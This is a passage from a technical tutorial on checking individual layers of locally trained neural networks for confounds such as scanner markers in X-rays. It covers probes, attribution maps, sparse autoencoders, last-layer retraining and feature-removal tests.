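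Murali and colleagues also used end-to-end training. In their network for detecting collapsed lungs, many predictions settled as early as layers 4 and 40 of 121, and these early peaks were visible after one epoch. Grad-CAM maps of the early layers highlighted chest drains and other irrelevant objects. The finished network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. Measuring where predictions settle requires the later layers, but a similar warning sign can be found in a single layer. If a first layer is already enough to predict a disease that radiologists find difficult to diagnose, the inspector should find out how.

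*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) points out that a simple feature is not always a confound and may be the best predictor available. Networks also don't always learn a confound that is present. Murali and colleagues placed one picture above another. The lower picture defined the class, and the upper one was perfectly correlated with it. When the upper picture was a photograph and the lower one was an item of clothing, which is easier to classify than the photograph, the network was still 99% accurate after they blanked out the photograph. When the upper picture was a handwritten digit, which is easier to classify than clothing, accuracy without it fell to 51%, about the level of guessing. Researchers should therefore check first for possible confounds that are easier to recognise than the real feature.

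Software can also help identify possible confounds. In one experiment, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranked the visual concepts that a model used to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the images that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads. Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, report using a framework based on interpretability methods to find both planted and naturally occurring artefacts in four medical datasets. Any candidate found this way still has to pass the editing test.

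Looking for mistakes works only if the data contain exceptions. If every pneumonia scan has the marker and no healthy scan does, a layer that relies entirely on the marker makes no errors, and nothing in the dataset will reveal that reliance. The inspector then needs scans from another hospital. The decoder method of Terres-Escudero and colleagues could help because its maps also show what an image lacks. On a pneumonia scan from a hospital that doesn't print markers, a negative patch in the corner would suggest that the layer's stored examples of pneumonia include the marker.

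## What a layer cannot show without the layers above it

Inspecting a layer on its own can show that the layer encodes a feature or that the layer's own readout relies on it. The layer encodes the feature if someone can recover it from the activations, for example with a probe. The readout relies on the feature if changing the feature in the image changes the readout's value. Neither finding establishes that the finished network uses the feature, meaning that changing it at this layer changes the final output. That also depends on the weights of the layers above, which may not exist yet. For the same reason, a gradient map of the layer's own readout needs only the layers up to $\ell$, while a map of the finished network's output, $F(x)$, also needs the layers above.

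### Two classifiers on the same layer

Suppose a layer has one unit that detects a lesion and one that detects the scanner's marker. The layer's own readout gives each unit a weight of 0.5. A later classifier, A, could give the lesion unit a weight of 1 and the marker unit a weight of 0, while another, B, could give them weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Image | Activations (lesion, marker) | Layer's readout | Classifier A | Classifier B |
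|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and marker | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lesion only | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Marker only | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the image with only the marker, the layer's readout is 0.5, while A gives 0 and B gives 0.8. The layer's attribution map is the same in both cases because the layer is unchanged. The map correctly shows that the readout relies on the marker, but as a prediction of how much the finished network relies on it, the map is too high for A and too low for B.

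The training data may not determine which classifier the network ends up with. If lesions and markers always occur together, the data contains only the cases in the first and last rows of the table, and all three readouts agree on those. The outcome then depends on things like the starting weights and the other features that later layers learn.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network end to end on bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They then froze the hidden layers and fitted a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers of every combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Because the hidden layers did not change, any map of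 a hidden layer's own readout would have stayed the same.

That network had already learned from ImageNet, which may be where its bird features came from. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, on images with an easy digit above a harder picture. When each digit always appeared with the same class of picture in training, the network misclassified every image in the worst group of mismatched pairs. A new classifier on the network's last convolutional features could still identify the harder picture when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. With colour photographs, this worked well only if some training images were mismatched.

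### Why a clean map does not rule out a confound

Conversely, a network can use the marker even when a map shows no trace of it. If the readout in the example had weights (1, 0), its map would show only the lesion, but the marker unit would still be there and classifier B could still rely on it.

Fitting a linear probe for the marker would catch this case, but not every case. Suppose that two units are either both active or both silent when the marker is absent, and that exactly one of them is active when it is present. If all four patterns are equally common, the activations are:

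| Activations | Marker | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2-a_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Absent | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Absent | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Present | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Present | 1 |

The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) with or without the marker. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy therefore can't do better than assigning every image a 50% probability of having the marker. Yet two ReLU units in the next layer can recover the marker perfectly, as the last column shows.

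Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove a related result for a single classifier with no hidden layers. They place four clusters of data in the four quadrants of a plane, with the hidden property present in two opposite quadrants. A linear classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, and therefore the property, because choosing the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step. They also show that with two classes, the predictions can't leak the property, under certain assumptions about the classifier. That guarantee would cover a yes-or-no diagnosis made directly from the inspected layer, but not one made after further hidden layers.

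This affects the pasting test from the previous section. In the four-pattern example, adding the marker might raise a readout for some scans and lower it for others, so the average change over 200 scans is zero. An inspector should also record the average absolute change and how far the whole activation vector moves. If pasting the marker leaves every activation in the layer unchanged and no connection bypasses the layer, no later layer can respond to the marker. This is the only case in which examining a single layer can rule out use of the marker. But real activations nearly always change a little, and later layers can amplify small differences.

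### Evidence from networks trained end to end

The studies in this part all inspected networks trained end to end. They show how much the information a layer encodes can differ from the information the network uses, but not how often the two differ after local training.

Much of the evidence comes from research on probes. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method's limitations in language research, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their main task doesn't require. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also distinguishes between recovering information and showing that a network depends on it, and suggests that some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing.

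Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of error in one network, a vision transformer that counts black shapes. A vision transformer keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch of the image, and makes its prediction from one extra token. They copied tokens from the network's run on one image into its run on another, a technique called activation patching. In the middle layers, copying one shape's token from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the network's count from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count only weakly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect.

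The architecture partly explains that last result, since after the last layer the prediction depends only on the extra token. But the extra token showed the same mismatch. Probes could recover the count from it by the middle layers, while patching it changed the prediction only in the final layers. The pattern held across 20 pairs of simple synthetic images.

Another line of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared two ways of training them on GPT-2 small, an early language model. If $c$ holds the strengths of the chosen directions and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, the two losses are

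$$L_{\text{local}}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\phi\lVert c\rVert_1,\qquad L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)+\phi\lVert c\rVert_1.$$

The local loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the layer. The end-to-end loss compares the original output $y$ with $\hat y$, the output produced by passing $\hat a$ through the rest of the frozen network. In both cases, $\phi$ controls how strongly the loss favors using few directions.

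At layer 6, the local dictionary used an average of 69.4 active directions per word fragment to preserve the model's performance about as well as the end-to-end dictionary did with 27.5. Many of the local directions therefore described variation that mattered little to the output. Before layer 10, for example, Braun and colleagues found that the direction in which activations varied most, largely because of extreme values at the start of a text, had almost no influence on the output at later positions, yet the local dictionary reproduced it faithfully. Swapping its value at those later positions for one from another text changed the output less than the same swap did for any of the other 29 leading directions.

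While a locally trained network is incomplete, an inspector can train only a local dictionary, whose directions may include many that the finished network will not use. The same caution applies to layer-wise autoencoders, which are trained for reconstruction. End-to-end dictionaries can produce the right output through a different computation in the later layers, and their directions differed considerably between random starts. Adding a penalty for deviating from the original activations in later layers largely fixed both problems, and the dictionary still needed only 36.8 active directions.

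Units are usually named by looking at the inputs that activate them most, which leaves a similar gap. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise descriptions of language-model features that consider only where in the text a feature fires and its immediate effect there. They call this locality bias, where "locality" refers to position in the text, not the training method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding word fragments explained a unit's activation well only in the first three layers. For more than half of the predictions, the first-layer unit that contributed most was active earlier in the text than the position where the model made the prediction.

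Arora and colleagues instead describe each feature by two lists of scores. One gives each input part's contribution to the feature, and the other gives the feature's contribution to each possible output, $a_j\,\partial F/\partial a_j$. They often found features with similar input scores and opposite effects on the output. In an image network, for example, two units might both respond to the scanner's marker, but one would raise the pneumonia score and the other would lower it. Their top images would look alike, and a researcher could tell the units apart only by using the finished network.

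Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that align with a probe to those that affect a model's answers. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with an existing probe that detects whether a statement is true, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

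Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which gave those features some advantage in the comparison. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. Still, the features with the greatest weight in the probe were clearly not the ones that most influenced the model.

### When a layer discards what later layers need

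A layer can also look better than it is because its own readout performs well. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, split a 32-layer network into equal modules and trained each with a simple auxiliary classifier on CIFAR-10. The test error rose with the number of modules:

| Modules | 1 (end-to-end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 7.37 | 10.30 | 16.07 | 21.19 | 24.59 |

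Linear classifiers on the early layers did much better after local training than after end-to-end training. But later local modules added little, and the end-to-end network overtook the locally trained one in deeper layers. To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated the total class information in each layer by training a separate convolutional network to predict the class from that layer's activations. The estimate stayed constant with depth in the end-to-end network but dropped in the first few modules of the locally trained one. These modules had kept what a simple classifier could use immediately and discarded weaker or more complicated evidence.

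Such a loss is permanent in a plain chain of layers, because for any label $y$

$$I(a_{\ell+1};y)\le I(a_\ell;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that the activations reveal about the label. A high score from the auxiliary classifier is therefore weak evidence that a layer is sufficient for the layers above it. A better test is to train the same small multi-layer network on the inputs of layer $\ell$ and on its outputs, and compare the two on new images. If accuracy drops noticeably, the layer has probably discarded something useful, although the small network may also just find the new format harder to learn from. For a Forward-Forward layer, every image needs the same label pattern during this test, since otherwise the small network could read the answer from the label.

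Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a decoder to each module, which has to reconstruct the image from the activations. With 16 modules, a larger auxiliary classifier alone reduced the error from 24.59% to 16.21%. Adding the decoder reduced it to 14.23%, and replacing cross-entropy with a contrastive loss brought it down to 12.75%. Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, recommend nearly the opposite. Their loss for each layer is

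$$L_\ell=\beta H(a_\ell)+\text{cross-entropy},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the activations, so each layer should keep as little as possible beyond what predicts the label. They argue that other local objectives let redundant information through, and report accuracy comparable to end-to-end training.

Neither compressing a layer nor training it with a decoder removes a confound. The scanner's marker can survive compression because it helps to predict the label in the training data, and training with a decoder favors keeping it because it helps to reconstruct the image. The choice still matters for early inspection. A layer trained with a decoder is more likely to be sufficient, but it holds more features that its readout ignores and a later layer might use. Compression leaves fewer of these features, at a greater risk of discarding something useful.

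Widening the layers is another way to limit the loss. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (October 2026) compared local and end-to-end training on four-layer convolutional networks. Their main training objective was that of Barlow Twins, the label-free method from the previous section. In the local version, they trained each layer for 250 epochs and froze it before adding the next. They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the 200 closest training images.

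| Width | Local, layer by layer (%) | End-to-end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 63.60 | 67.69 |
| 8× | 75.37 | 77.32 |
| 16× | 77.03 | 77.83 |
| 32× | 78.29 | 75.39 |

In eight-layer networks, a sixteenfold increase in width added 12.01 points for local training and 0.07 for end-to-end training, nearly closing the gap between the two methods.

Local training leads at the greatest width partly because end-to-end training's accuracy declines. In one run, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.43% after 260 epochs and then got worse. Decreasing the learning rate over time raised its final accuracy at that width to 77.08%. With a second label-free objective, SimCLR, end-to-end training kept a small lead even at the greatest width. Mansur and Zylberberg did not test supervised training, where Wang and colleagues had found the loss of class information.

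These results give an inspector less reason to worry about whether a wide layer is sufficient, but it still needs testing, because accuracy at the top of a network doesn't show how much class information each lower layer kept. A wide layer also has room for more features that its own readout ignores, so a clean map is less reassuring. An early layer remains a poor guide to the finished network. In the widest locally trained networks, the differences between classes grew relative to the variation within them each time Mansur and Zylberberg added a layer.

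### Layers that cooperate

Some methods recover accuracy by letting layers influence each other's training, which weakens the isolation that makes early inspection possible. Beigzad (2025), in *NetworkFF*, does this for Forward-Forward by adding the goodness of the other layers to each layer's own:

$$G_\ell^{\text{collab}}=G_\ell+\gamma_\ell\sum_{k\ne\ell}\alpha_{\ell k}G_k.$$

The constant $\gamma_\ell$ sets the strength of the cooperation, and $\alpha_{\ell k}$ is the influence of layer $k$ on layer $\ell$. In a network with two hidden layers of 500 units, accuracy on MNIST rose from 92.0% to 92.6% with a fixed $\gamma_\ell$ and to 93.8% with a learned one. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 81.0% to 81.8% with a fixed $\gamma_\ell$ and to 83.0% with a learned one.

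Adding the other layers' goodness affects what layer $\ell$ learns even if no gradient passes between layers. In that case, the size of the layer's update for a positive example is proportional to $1/(1+e^{G_\ell^{\text{collab}}})$. If the layer's own goodness is 1 and the other layers add nothing, this factor is 0.27. If the other layers add 3, it falls to 0.018, and the layer learns almost nothing from that example. Later layers therefore help determine which examples an earlier layer learns from. If the gradient does pass through the other layers' goodness, the training is no longer local.

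Beigzad trains the layers one after another, with all of them contributing goodness throughout. While the first layer trains, the second still has its random starting weights, which partly determine what the first layer learns. Researchers can examine the first layer once its training ends, but they should repeat the training with different starting weights in the layers above before trusting a detailed finding. If all the layers train together, none is ready to examine until the whole network has settled.

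Training in blocks leaves fewer points to inspect than training layer by layer. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) describes block training as a continuous range between layer-wise and end-to-end training, depending on how far gradients travel. Overlapping blocks, which Mansur and Zylberberg mention as another successful approach, delay inspection further because part of each block also learns from the next one.

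Finishing each module before starting the next is better for inspection, but it can make the network less accurate. Wang and colleagues compared this schedule with training all modules together. On a 110-layer network, finishing the modules in turn raised the error from 6.42% to 7.34% with two modules, and from 7.30% to 8.39% with four. They suggest that when modules train together, the changing output of unfinished modules acts as noise that keeps later ones from overfitting.

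### The removal test

Once the network is complete, an inspector can check whether the early reading was right. The easiest check is to paste the marker onto healthy scans again and record the finished network's output. In a plain chain of layers, any change in that output must have passed through layer $\ell$. A change shows that the network responds to the marker, but not whether it does so through the feature the inspector found. To test that, the inspector has to remove the feature at layer $\ell$.

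*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. It removes a property from a representation and measures how the predictions of the later classifier change. Probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much a property mattered for the task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four things to establish:

- The representation contains the property.
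- Performance drops after its removal.
- The drop is larger than after removing the same amount of random information.
- Adding the property back restores most of the performance.

For the scanner's marker, pairs of scans with and without a pasted marker make the removal straightforward. The inspector computes the average difference that the marker makes to the activations,

$$\delta=\text{average of }\big[a_\ell(x_{\text{marker}})-a_\ell(x)\big],$$

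and then resets the activations along that direction to their average value $\bar a$ for unmarked scans:

$$a'=a-\frac{\delta^\top(a-\bar a)}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta.$$

In the example with two units, $\delta=(0,1)$, so the removal sets the marker unit to 0. For the image with only the marker, the layer's readout falls by 0.5. Classifier A's output doesn't change, and classifier B's falls by 0.8.

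This is a form of mean projection. *LEACE* (2023) gives a more refined formula that makes the smallest overall change needed to hide a property from every linear classifier. Pairs matter for both methods because, if most marked scans show pneumonia, an ordinary comparison of marked and unmarked scans also picks up the disease, and removing the difference would damage the diagnosis. Afterward, a new probe should fail to find the marker, while a probe for pneumonia should do about as well as before.

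The inspector then runs the downstream layers on $a'$. In a Forward-Forward network, the inspector should make the edit after length normalisation, because the next layer receives the normalised activations. If the network sums goodness across layers, layer $\ell$ also contributes directly to the prediction, and the inspector should measure that contribution separately.

As a control, Tiwari and colleagues removed random features, but this may change very little because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive for any one input. A stricter control moves the activations in a random direction, as far as removing the chosen features does. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model kept answering "true" or "false" after each removal, since nonsense answers would only show that they had broken it. For an image classifier, one could similarly check that accuracy on unmarked scans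 stays about the same.

To compare the result with the early reading, both need the same scale. In the previous section's invented example, the marker accounted for 60% of the gap between pneumonia scans and healthy scans in the layer's own readout. Suppose that the corresponding gap in the finished network's logit is 10. These are possible results for healthy scans with a pasted marker, again with invented numbers:

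| Change at the layer | Final logit, network A | Final logit, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Marker direction removed | −0.4 | −7.0 |
| Random direction, equally large change | ±0.3 | ±0.3 |

In network A, the marker accounts for about 4% of the gap, hardly more than the control, so the later layers make little use of it. In network B, it accounts for 70%, so the early warning was justified.

The network may still use the marker even if removing $\delta$ has little effect, because linear removal leaves patterns like the four-pattern example intact. In that example $\delta$ is zero on average, so there is no direction to remove. If pasting the marker changes the final output but removing $\delta$ doesn't reverse the change, the later layers are getting information about the marker from something else in the layer. The inspector can then replace groups of units with their values from the unmarked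 copy of the same scan to narrow down which units carry that information.

The result determines what to retrain. If the later layers rely on a marker that the layer's own readout ignored, it may be enough to retrain those later layers on scans where the marker is equally common in both classes, as it was for Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifier. If the finished network ignores a marker that the layer encodes, the layer can stay as it is, but the inspector should repeat the test whenever someone fine-tunes the network or replaces its classifier.
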